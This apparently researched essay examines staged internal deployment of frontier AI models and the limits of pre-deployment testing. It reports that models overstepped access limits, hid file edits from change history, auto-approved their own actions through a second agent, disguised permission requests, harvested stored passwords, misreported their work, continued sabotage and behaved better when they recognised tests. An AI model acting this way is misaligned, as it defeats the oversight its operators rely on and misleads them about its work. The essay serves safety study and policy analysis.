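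Some models are deployed only inside the company that developed them. By August 2026 Anthropic's staff were heavily using Model 2, which was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Anthropic had no plans to release it, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. A safety check that applies only before release would never cover such a model.

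### The 24-hour window for Claude Mythos Preview

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic had no separate check between the tests during training and internal use. Early snapshots of a model could therefore work in coding tools with "auto mode", which lets a model carry out many actions without asking a person first. In early 2026, Mythos Preview showed such strong abilities during training that Anthropic added a check to get some assurance that the model would not damage the company's infrastructure.

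For 24 hours, Anthropic kept the first deployable version out of agentic tools such as Claude Code, its coding agent, and let only a small group of testers use it. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. These included:

- A large automated audit, in which another AI model tries to provoke misbehaviour in simulated situations. The team also ran a version that suppressed evaluation awareness by altering the model's internal signals.
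- Tests of the model's ability to evade safeguards.
- Checks for sandbagging, or deliberately poor performance, on tests of dangerous abilities.
- Measurements of how well the model could reason without writing anything down. This matters because many monitors read a model's written reasoning.
- A replay of one week of real requests that staff had made to coding agents.
- A review of the model's recent behaviour in reinforcement learning.
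- Attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal cryptographic keys or its own weights, the adjustable numbers that make up the trained network.

The model refused to help steal the weights or keys, even under pressure. In one test, it told the user about malicious instructions instead of following them. The team found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing a harmful goal of its own.

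Other results were less reassuring. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing, and it could do more reasoning without writing it down. It sometimes misrepresented its work by claiming steps it had not carried out or submitting mathematical proofs it knew were wrong. Anthropic judged these faults harder to spot than in a weaker model, but still detectable.

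The team combined its findings into a recommendation to proceed. Research leaders reviewed it and lifted the block, and staff began using the model on 24 February. The procedure resembled a short readiness review, and everyone who took part worked for the company that wanted to use the model.

### What the window missed

The most concerning behaviour appeared only once staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one, an employee asked for help preparing some code, and the model posted it on a public web page against the employee's wishes. In another, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then kept the edits out of the project's change history.

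An automated monitor reviewed transcripts of internal use after the event. It found these rates, mostly for early versions:

| Behaviour | How often it occurred |
|---|---|
| Trying to get around a restriction | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses |
| Starting another agent with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses |
| Clearly dishonest behaviour | Fewer than 1 in 500,000 responses |
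| Unauthorised transfer of data | Fewer than 1 in 500,000 responses |
| Clear attempts to cover up a violation | Fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 Claude Code transcripts |

Most of these rates are for single responses, and a long task can take hundreds. If each task took 200 responses and one response in 10,000 included an attempt to get around a restriction, about 2% of tasks would contain such an attempt. The attempts were most common when the model lacked access it needed or a software fault blocked its work. Agents in the cybersecurity evaluations also misbehaved when their tasks were impossible.

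Anthropic gives several reasons why testers missed the worst behaviour during the window. It appeared in long working sessions on networked computers, which are hard to imitate convincingly in the automated audit. It was also rare, so testers would have needed many transcripts to find it. The 24-hour limit encouraged them to focus on blatant failures. The small test group gave the model less varied work than it later received, but a larger group would have exposed more of the company to an unexamined model.

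A longer window would have helped with the rare failures, but not with the unrealistic tasks. The replay of real requests was a sensible attempt to make the tests more realistic, but once the new model takes an action that the old one didn't, the recording no longer shows how the company's systems would have responded. Testers would need working copies of those systems to find out.

In training, the model had tried to get around network restrictions in about one in 2,000 task attempts, and succeeded in about one in 10,000. Anthropic says its monitoring had shown loosely similar behaviour before it deployed the model, but that it did not know whether this would carry over to real work. OpenAI had a comparable experience with its model for long tasks.

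Anthropic describes the window as a coarse check for the most acute dangers but considers it worthwhile. The test results were a reasonable basis for starting internal use cautiously, but a weaker one for the broad use that followed, because the tests had barely covered long sessions without close supervision.

### Later models in 2026

Anthropic committed to repeating the check for future models and planned two improvements. It would rehearse the tests on an earlier snapshot to find faults in the tests, and run more evaluations inside the coding tools that staff use. Its August Risk Report has a section on a "pre-internal-deployment review process", which suggests that the check has become a regular step. Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model (one of the most capable models), according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put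 ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

When a new model is only a small advance, Anthropic relies partly on comparison with earlier models. In July, Anthropic reasoned that Claude Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties. This is like flying an aircraft within an envelope the team has already tested. This argument is weaker after a large advance, and Anthropic gave less weight to the good record of its earlier models when it assessed Mythos Preview.

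In its September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, citing uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The evidence that changed the rating came from tests meant to measure hacking ability, not alignment.

The November system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 includes sections on behaviour during pilot use and on sandbox escapes (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*), so Anthropic still treats early use as a source of evidence alongside tests. Tests may also be getting harder to interpret. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's analysis linked the model's recognition of a test to a choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). This makes it less safe to assume that a model will behave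 at work as it did during a short test period.

### Who may use a model, and what it may do

Developers can widen access to a new model in two separate ways. They can let more people use it, starting with a few testers and moving to all staff, chosen partners and finally the public. They can also let the model do more, from only reading files, to taking actions that a person approves one at a time, to acting without approval.

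A developer could let all its staff use a model that can only read, which exposes the model to varied requests but limits what it can change. Or it could let five testers use a model that acts on its own, which tests the model's independent behaviour in a few places that people can watch closely.

Limits on what a model may do need enforcement outside the model. Early versions of Mythos Preview tried to get past all three kinds of limit:

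| Intended limit | What the model did | A way to enforce the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Tried to post a comment on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with a false note calling the command a dry run | Give the model an account that cannot post or change anything |
| Act with approval | Started a second agent and wrote a script that pressed the approval key for it | Take approvals through a device or account that the model cannot operate |
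| Act alone, with automatic checks | Disguised a request for higher permissions after the first check had blocked it | Add a second check, which is what stopped it in this case |

A model with read-only access can still make changes if it finds a key that allows them. In several cases the model searched the memory of running programs and found passwords or keys, including some for messaging services and for the system that stores the company's code. Staff therefore need to remove any keys from the places a model can read before giving it read-only access.

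A flight test team usually changes one variable at a time so it can tell which change caused a problem. Anthropic appears to have changed two at once in February, when Mythos Preview went from a small test group to wide internal use and gained access to agentic tools. It could have added an intermediate stage in which more staff used the model but had to approve its actions.

However, frequent approvals break up the long, independent sessions in which the worst behaviour appeared, just as running a robot slowly hides the faults that appear at full speed. People who approve hundreds of requests a day may also stop reading them. Approval can prevent damage while staff get to know a model, but it's a poor test of how the model will act without it. To test that, a few testers need to let the model act alone on work they can undo.

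In its public releases, Anthropic uses the first scale to decide part of the second. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that everyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. This protects mainly against misuse by customers. It does not address what the model might do on its own initiative, so Anthropic had separately urged partners not to use Mythos Preview where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

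### The 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that whenever the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its researchers will wait 14 days before using it to help develop better successors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Amodei called this an experiment and said the period might grow longer.

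The danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models, which then build even better ones. Amodei says that models cannot yet do this without human intervention and understanding, but might be able to in the near future. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated AI was already accelerating research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3.

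The 14-day rule covers less of the company's work than the Mythos Preview window did:

| | Mythos Preview window | 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic holds back | Agentic use by staff outside a small test group | Research aimed at improving future models |
| Length | 24 hours | 14 days |
| Main danger it addresses | Damage to the company's own systems | AI accelerating its own development |

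During the 14 days, staff could still use the model for other work, such as fixing security flaws. The model could delete files or leak a password during that work, so the wait does not replace a check before internal deployment.

The effect of the wait on research depends on how much better the new model is. Suppose researchers keep working with the old model for a wait of w days, and the new model would make them s times as fast. They complete work in those w days that would have taken w/s days with the new model. The time they lose is:

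delay = w × (1 − 1/s)

Amodei recommends a longer wait than Anthropic has adopted, of 60 to 90 days. The formula gives these delays:

| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11.2 days | 48 days | 72 days |

METR's factor of 1.9 cannot be used for s, because it compares research with and without AI help, while s compares one model with the next. If a typical new model speeds up research by 20%, the 14-day wait delays research by little more than two days. The wait is therefore a small burden on Anthropic, but it also hardly slows research today.

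The wait would matter more if AI could produce a successor within days. With a 14-day wait, at most about 26 models a year could each help build the next, however fast they worked. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the limit would be between four and six. The speed cap on an industrial robot similarly limits fast movements without affecting slow ones.

A waiting rule must also clearly define when the wait starts and what work is forbidden. Anthropic's staff used early versions of Mythos Preview while its training continued. If the wait started at the end of training and the rule didn't cover earlier snapshots, researchers could use a snapshot to improve the next model before the wait began. It can also be hard to say what counts as improving a future model. For example, code that makes training more reliable might serve both safety and capability.

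Amodei wants limits of this kind in federal law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles: speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, and control over the general pace of development. According to Constantin, companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or deployed one internally. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that government agencies, or organisations they license, would carry out mandatory tests.

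### Other developers' practices

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) calls for sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. Training takes place offline, and work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Staff can also stop the output of models in research within 35 seconds of giving the order. At the rate of the July incident, OpenAI's agents would exchange about six messages and files in that time.

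OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues for a check before internal deployment. It says developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This makes sense because a model can do harm during such training, as ROME did. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually become a full safety case, meaning a comprehensive argument about risk with evidence for each step.

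New evidence about a model can also lead to stronger safeguards before release. In August, OpenAI had preliminary signs that its upcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes plans to secure its research environments and expand monitoring of models' written reasoning. The next month, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Such reports let outsiders learn from failures during internal use, although the company chooses what to include.

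Google DeepMind extended its Frontier Safety Framework to large-scale internal deployments in September 2025. Under that version, if a model reaches a set level of ability in machine-learning research, the company reviews a safety case before using it widely internally. A model just below that level would not trigger the review but might still take reckless actions with a password that gives it broad access, so a general check before internal use is still needed.

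### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also explain in it how they review those risks before deciding to use a model extensively inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to escape controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

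SB 53 requires no waiting period or outside test before internal use. Developers largely write their own standards, which the state can enforce. Most of the Mythos Preview incidents would probably not have been reportable, because Anthropic judged that they did not significantly raise the risk of serious harm.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI focuses more on release. By the time a company that has signed the code puts a model on the European market, it normally has to give regulators a report on the model's risks, and in many cases it also needs independent evaluations. The code also calls for lighter tests during development. Companies choose when to run these tests, and the trigger can depend on who has access to the model and what tools it has. Developers can use the same two factors to stage access.

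In Europe, it is harder to tell whether the rules cover a model that never reaches the market. According to a recital (an explanatory passage) in the EU's AI Act, the rules for general-purpose models should not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company might argue that this exempts a model such as Model 2, but it would have difficulty showing that the use was not essential if its staff used the model to build products for customers.

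Outside reviewers have had limited access to internal deployments. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto the review's publication or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. But reviewers who read only a company's account cannot check whether its monitors work or what access its models really have.

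GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's so they can examine how companies monitor their internal agents, what permissions the agents have, and how well aligned the models are. It recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Anthropic agreed in October to an assessment by METR and has begun working with embedded evaluators. Continuous assessment suits internal deployment because staff may give a model new tools long after any initial review.

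### The case against waiting

Holding back a new model can delay security fixes. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and Anthropic gave it to partners so that they could fix such flaws before attackers found them. While a developer holds back a model like this, the flaws remain, and an attacker with a different model might find them first.

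This is a good reason to let a small security team use a new model early, under supervision. It is a weaker objection to the 14-day wait, because the wait applies only to research on future models. Delay can also free people for defensive work. Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The Straits Times reports that this helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

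A company that holds back a model alone may also lose customers and influence to less cautious rivals without slowing the field much. Amodei describes six weeks as substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The day before the announcement, according to Constantin, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model. Amodei also rejects a complete halt to AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

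These arguments are stronger against long waits than short ones. A 24-hour window uses about 2% of a six-week lead, while a 90-day wait could set a developer back by more than the whole lead if the new model greatly speeds up research. Anthropic's choice of 14 days, instead of the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends, is consistent with competitive pressure. A law covering every US developer would remove most of the disadvantage relative to other US developers, but not relative to developers abroad.

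Another objection is that staff discovered Mythos Preview's worst behaviour by using the model, so a longer period without use might only have postponed the discovery. Waiting is useful if testers can spend the time trying the model on realistic work. Anthropic already has some of the means to do this, because its automated audit can run Claude Code on isolated computers with copies of the company's real code. Testers could give a new model several days of long tasks there, with no real passwords and no connection to the original systems, before it works on the code the company depends on.

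## Whether a passed early stage predicts the next one

Testing a new model on copies of a company's code is useful only if the model later behaves similarly on the originals. A robot on a strap and an aircraft on a slow first flight raise the same question. The case for activating a system in stages has five premises:

- Limits keep the harm from an early failure small.
- The system behaves under those limits much as it will without them.
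- The system does not behave differently because it is in a test.
- People go on to use the same system that engineers tested.
- Failures become visible early enough for someone to act.

If the limits hold but the other premises are false, an early stage is safe, but engineers learn very little from it. The test may cause damage if the limits don't hold.

### Limits and the size of a failure

Engineers can usually calculate the worst case for a robot or aircraft in advance. A strap strong enough to stop a falling 47 kg humanoid will stop it whichever control policy it is running. These calculations can be wrong, as SpaceX found with the explosive charges meant to destroy Starship in flight, but a rocket does not look for ways to defeat its safeguards.

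An agentic model may search for a way past its limits, and finding one can turn a small failure into a large one. If a developer gives a model access to only 1,000 of a million customer records, but one of those 1,000 contains an administrator's password, the model can use it to reach the rest.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) calls for test environments that prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. Developers can do this for many kinds of harm. A model on a computer with no network connection can't email anyone, and a model working on invented customer records can't leak real ones. But each of these measures makes the test less like real work.

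### Behaviour once the limits come off

Measurements of an aircraft at 200 knots predict its behaviour at 220 well, because the forces on it change with speed in a known way. Prediction fails when a limit on the early test changes the behaviour being measured. The runway did this to the YF-16's roll control, and a joint limit did it to the X2's policy.

There is no equation for predicting how a model will behave with permission to act from how it behaves with read-only access. If a model cannot send money, testers cannot see what it would do with a bank account. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* recounts an extreme version of this problem, in which developers have no opportunity to train an AI not to replace people with puppets because it could never do so during training. The paper then disputes the conclusion that others draw from this.

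Limits can also cause misbehaviour, as when Mythos Preview tried to get around restrictions that blocked its work. Some failures seen under tight limits may therefore disappear with wider access, though wider access may also make new ones possible.

Testers can partly overcome this by giving the model a false opportunity inside a closed environment, such as a decoy password or an imitation payment system. Decoys are informative only if the model does not detect that they are fake. Testers can also add one permission at a time and predict the result, as flight test teams do. If a team expects two attempts to exceed instructions in the next 1,000 tasks and sees 12, it should stop and find the reason, even if none of them caused harm.

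### Models that recognise a test

A robot arm has no information about whether anyone is testing it, so it cannot behave differently during a test. A machine can do this if its software detects tests. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

A language model can recognise a test without anyone writing software for that purpose. Its training text includes material about AI testing, and a test may contain clues such as an invented company or an oddly convenient password. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how the model recognised a test of its ability to find obscure information on the web, then decrypted the answers. When it did this, its score reflected its skill at breaking the test more than its skill at searching. Evaluation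 awareness is a bigger problem for staged activation if it makes a model behave better in tests than at work.

A model may recognise that it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic looked for this in Mythos Preview by examining the model's internal signals just before each reply. A tool turned the signals into short descriptions, and a grader checked these for signs that the model was treating the situation as a test. After removing scenarios that openly mentioned testing or monitoring, the researchers found such signs in about 29% of transcripts from their main set of behavioural tests.

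That figure appears to count separate conversations. Of individual turns, 7.6% showed awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 83% showed none. In one case, the model refused to help buy weapons-grade uranium and wrote about the dangers of nuclear proliferation, while the tool's descriptions mentioned a safety evaluation. In ordinary coding work by Anthropic's staff, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed awareness. The gap suggests that the model could often tell tests from real work, although the higher stakes in the test scenarios may explain some of it. The measurement is rough, because a second method of detecting awareness agreed with it only weakly.

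Anthropic has used a different scale for later models, so the rise from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2 can't be compared with the earlier 29% figure. An investigator with tools for reading internal signals reviews each transcript, and another model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more counts as awareness that influenced a choice. According to cheema, 32% of transcripts reached this score for Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report how much the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or whether the change was for better or worse.

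Researchers outside a company usually cannot inspect a model's internal signals, but they can ask it questions. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

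These scores measure an ability that a model may not use unless asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on how well the models would recognise tests unprompted. But a model could hide the ability by deliberately answering wrongly, and no one has ruled that out.

### How much test awareness changes behaviour

A simple calculation shows when test awareness matters. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests and always behaves well in those, and fails at a rate *f* in the rest. Testers will then measure:

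measured failure rate = (1 − a) × f

If a model behaves well in the 29% of tests it recognises, and is equally likely to recognise any test, its true rate of misbehaviour is 1.4 times the measured rate. Testers could easily allow for an error of that size. But if it recognises exactly the tests in which it would otherwise misbehave, the measured rate will be zero however high the true rate is.

Anthropic found especially high awareness in scenarios about shutdown and about highly autonomous agents in high-stakes situations. These are the cases that matter most before a developer widens a model's access. The model's alignment scores in these scenarios were not obviously different from its scores elsewhere, which is somewhat reassuring.

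Anthropic also weakened the internal signals linked to test awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it. The altered model still behaved better than an unaltered Opus 4.6, and its tendency to deceive barely changed. Test awareness was therefore probably improving the results a little. The researchers kept the intervention weak to avoid garbled output, so some awareness may have remained.

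A small experiment on a later model found a larger effect. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, placed models in a test environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated much less than other models across peralice's planted traps, but it still exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task without a planted trap. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a developer that relies on planted traps could mistake a model's better recognition of traps for better behaviour.

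### Making tests more realistic

UK AISI has tried to remove the clues that distinguish a test from real use. *Investigating models for misalignment* describes a simulated workplace in which a model acts as a coding agent inside an AI company. To check the simulation's realism, researchers used it to run tasks from AISI's own use of Claude Code, then asked models to tell the results from the original records. The models could not do so reliably.

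Models can recognise a test from its surroundings or from its tasks, and the simulation removed only the first source of evaluation awareness. When researchers replaced the ordinary tasks with ones meant to reveal misalignment, models could again tell the test from real use if asked. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly and colleagues, 2026) states that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish the simulation's output from real use, but this holds only for the ordinary tasks.

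UK AISI later ran 297 scenarios on four newer models, including Mythos Preview. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports that none of the models sabotaged research unprompted, but all four could tell the scenarios from real use when asked. A task that gives a model a reason to sabotage safety research is inherently unusual, so more realistic file names and passwords may not make the scenarios much harder to recognize.

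Replaying real work avoids invented tasks, and Anthropic did this during its 24-hour window. But a recording still contains the previous model's messages. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the final messages in recorded conversations with a new model's own, and recordings from different companies' models still differed, whichever company's model judged them. Replay is therefore a partial remedy that works best when the recording comes from a similar model.

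### When a model takes real people for simulated ones

In July 2026, models made the opposite mistake during AISI's cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute was not sure at first when the agent had understood that its actions were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

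Järviniemi and colleagues recommend against dismissing such attacks on the grounds that the model believed nobody was real. Their second finding supports this, since the belief seems to have been partly an excuse. A model that makes this mistake in a test could also make it at work. Bad behaviour in a test is therefore fairly strong evidence of a problem, but good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety if the model may have recognised the test.

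Newer models behaved better in this investigation, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was improved training or test awareness, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The better behavior would be a reason to give the newer models wider access only if it came from improved training.

### New tools, new instructions and many copies

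In one respect, the premise that people use the same system engineers tested holds better for AI models than for robots. Two robot arms of the same type differ slightly in friction and wear, but a developer can copy a model's weights exactly, so once training stops, every copy of the final snapshot is the same network.

However, an agent's behaviour depends on its instructions and tools as well as its network. peralice's experiment suggests that a single line of instructions can change a cheating rate fivefold. The combination of tools also matters, because an agent can leak private files only if it can both read them and send messages. Ten optional tools allow 1,024 combinations, before counting different instructions.

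Flight test teams also face too many combinations to try them all. They can choose the most demanding ones because they know how weight, speed and altitude affect an aircraft. Developers have less to guide them, but they can similarly start by testing the combinations that allow irreversible harm. A customer who connects a new tool has modified the agent, in the sense that robot makers use, and has reason to repeat the affected tests.

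A test of one copy cannot reveal how copies will interact when many run together. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, and 1,000 can form 499,500. In OpenAI's July evaluation, agents shared discoveries that most of them had not made themselves.

One agent may also inherit another's unfinished work. In a separate set of tests, UK AISI gave models a task history in which the previous steps were the start of an attempt to sabotage safety research:

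| Model | How often it actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Opus 4.7 | Never |

Mythos Preview did not start any sabotage by itself in the unprompted tests. When it continued sabotage from a history that already contained reasoning about it, its output presented the work as harmless, contrary to its own reasoning, in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI acknowledges that these situations may never occur in real use, but they show that a clean record for one agent working alone does not guarantee a clean record for a group.

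Developers can treat the number of agents as another dimension of the envelope, increasing it from one to ten to 100 with a review after each step. Those reviews would be easier if the agents' shared channels were few and visible.

### Noticing a failure in time

In flutter tests, a wing's damping often falls over several test points before its vibration starts to grow, which can warn engineers before the wing is damaged. Some failures are more sudden, and the Morpheus lander's sensor data stopped without any warning that the team recognised.

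Some failures of agentic models go unnoticed for a long time, like the January 2026 break-in that Anthropic missed for seven months. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found the overlooked transcripts only while preparing material for METR. In a wider search afterward, software selected 9.2 million transcripts for a second review by Claude. Sabotage of safety research could take even longer to discover, because the effects might appear only in a later model.

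UK AISI contained its July incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the first unsanctioned action had happened three days earlier, so faster detection would have helped far more than faster containment. Live monitors can shorten the delay in detection, and reversible tasks reduce the harm it causes, but neither helps with a failure too rare to occur during the test.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

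The limits on what a supervised escape trial can prove apply to any rare failure. If a model fails in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, statisticians set this chance to 5%. For small p, the expression is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So np is about 3, which gives an upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, of:

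p ≈ 3/n

The same formula gives the number of runs needed to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault. For a fault that occurs in one of every 10,000 runs, this is about 30,000:

| Independent runs | Highest plausible failure rate after a clean test | Chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 1 of 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 63% |
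| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 95% |

A fault that occurs in about one of every 10,000 tasks still matters. If staff and customers give a model 100,000 tasks a day, the fault will occur about ten times a day.

Completing 30,000 realistic runs in a 24-hour test is difficult. If each run takes four hours, testers need to keep 5,000 going at once. A large developer could probably supply the computers, but someone also has to check the results. At ten minutes per transcript, reading them all would take 5,000 hours, or more than 200 people reading for the full 24 hours. An automated monitor can read them instead, but if it catches only half of the failures, the number of runs needed doubles to 60,000.

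A 24-hour test can therefore reveal failures that occur in one in 100 runs, and perhaps one in 1,000, but a clean result is little evidence against rarer ones. Extending the test by a few days does not change this much. It would take about three million runs to reliably reveal a fault that occurs once in a million. Anthropic reported that rate as the upper limit for clear cover-ups by Mythos Preview. If developers retrain the model to correct a fault, this produces a new snapshot, and strictly speaking the count of runs starts again.

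Aviation regulators want a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this through flight tests alone would take three billion hours. Instead, engineers measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often several would fail together. They can do this because the parts have known functions and, with careful design, mostly fail independently. A neural network has no comparable parts with known failure rates.

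### Why 30,000 runs may count as far fewer

The formula assumes independent runs, but testers often repeat a scenario many times with small changes. In one of Anthropic's hacking tests, Mythos Preview had to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser. It made 250 attempts, five from each of 50 starting points. Almost every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws, so the separate attempts mostly showed one way of solving the problem.

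Statisticians have an approximate correction for this. If testers run each scenario m times, and results within a scenario have a correlation of ρ, the number of runs is worth only:

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a test runs 300 scenarios 100 times each, for 30,000 runs in total. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.2, the test is equivalent to about 1,440 independent runs. Even with no failures, the true failure rate could then be as high as about one in 480, more than 20 times higher than the simple formula suggests. If the correlation is 1, the test is equivalent to only 300 independent runs, one per scenario.

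UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage in 297 scenarios. If each scenario counts once, however often it was repeated, the true rate in scenarios of that kind could still be about 1%. The result can't be used to estimate the rate in real work, because researchers wrote the scenarios instead of drawing them at random from what staff ask a model to do. New scenarios are therefore usually more useful than further repeats of the same ones.

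Test awareness can remove the independence between test runs altogether. If a model recognises every scenario as a test and behaves well for that reason, 30,000 clean runs are no better evidence than one. Monitored internal use partly avoids this problem and supplies many varied tasks. This makes it a valuable early test, but any failures it reveals happen outside the sandbox.

### The first critical try

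Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that learning from failures in stages will not work for the most powerful AI. In *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), the "first critical try" is the first time an AI operates at a level of ability where misalignment would kill everyone. The argument runs as follows:

- A misaligned AI above some level of ability could kill everyone.
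- People would not survive such a failure to try again.
- Developers can safely train and test only below that level, so alignment has to carry over from safe conditions to dangerous ones.
- Some problems appear only near or above that level.
- Engineers in a new field rarely get a hard problem right without many failures to learn from.

Yudkowsky concludes that an alignment method has to work the first time it matters, and expects that it won't. He thinks people could solve alignment if they had 100 years and unlimited retries.

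People who expect gradual progress doubt that a sharp boundary separates harmless systems from deadly ones. They think moderately capable AIs will cause serious but survivable accidents first, as models did on a small scale in July 2026. Defenders of the argument answer that even gradual progress eventually crosses the boundary. That is true, but gradual progress also affects how much developers can learn beforehand and how big the last step is. An aircraft that has flown at Mach 0.95 still has to pass Mach 1 for the first time, but its developers are far better prepared than if it had only taxied.

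Yudkowsky's definition of a critical failure implies that there would be no second attempt. It is unclear whether every misaligned AI above the boundary would succeed. Limits that do not depend on the AI's cooperation might stop such an AI, or at least expose it, but this argument weakens as models get better at defeating software limits.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* addresses the difficulty of carrying alignment over to dangerous conditions. Developers would create an aligned AI that could replace human researchers and leave it to solve the remaining problems, rather than align a vastly superior AI themselves. Each system would then have to align only a slightly more capable successor.

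The plan works only if AI becomes able to do this research before it becomes too dangerous to trust with it. Errors could also accumulate. If each handover has a 95% chance of preserving alignment and nobody corrects the failures, alignment has only a 36% chance of surviving 20 handovers. The odds improve considerably if people or earlier AIs can detect a bad handover and reverse it.

The claim that some problems stay hidden until it is too late is the hardest to test. Critics at Mechanize, an AI company, consider this kind of argument unfalsifiable. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* replies that current AIs probably know when they are being tested, and that an AI may not attempt a takeover until it expects to succeed. On this view, an aligned AI and a patient misaligned one would both behave well today.

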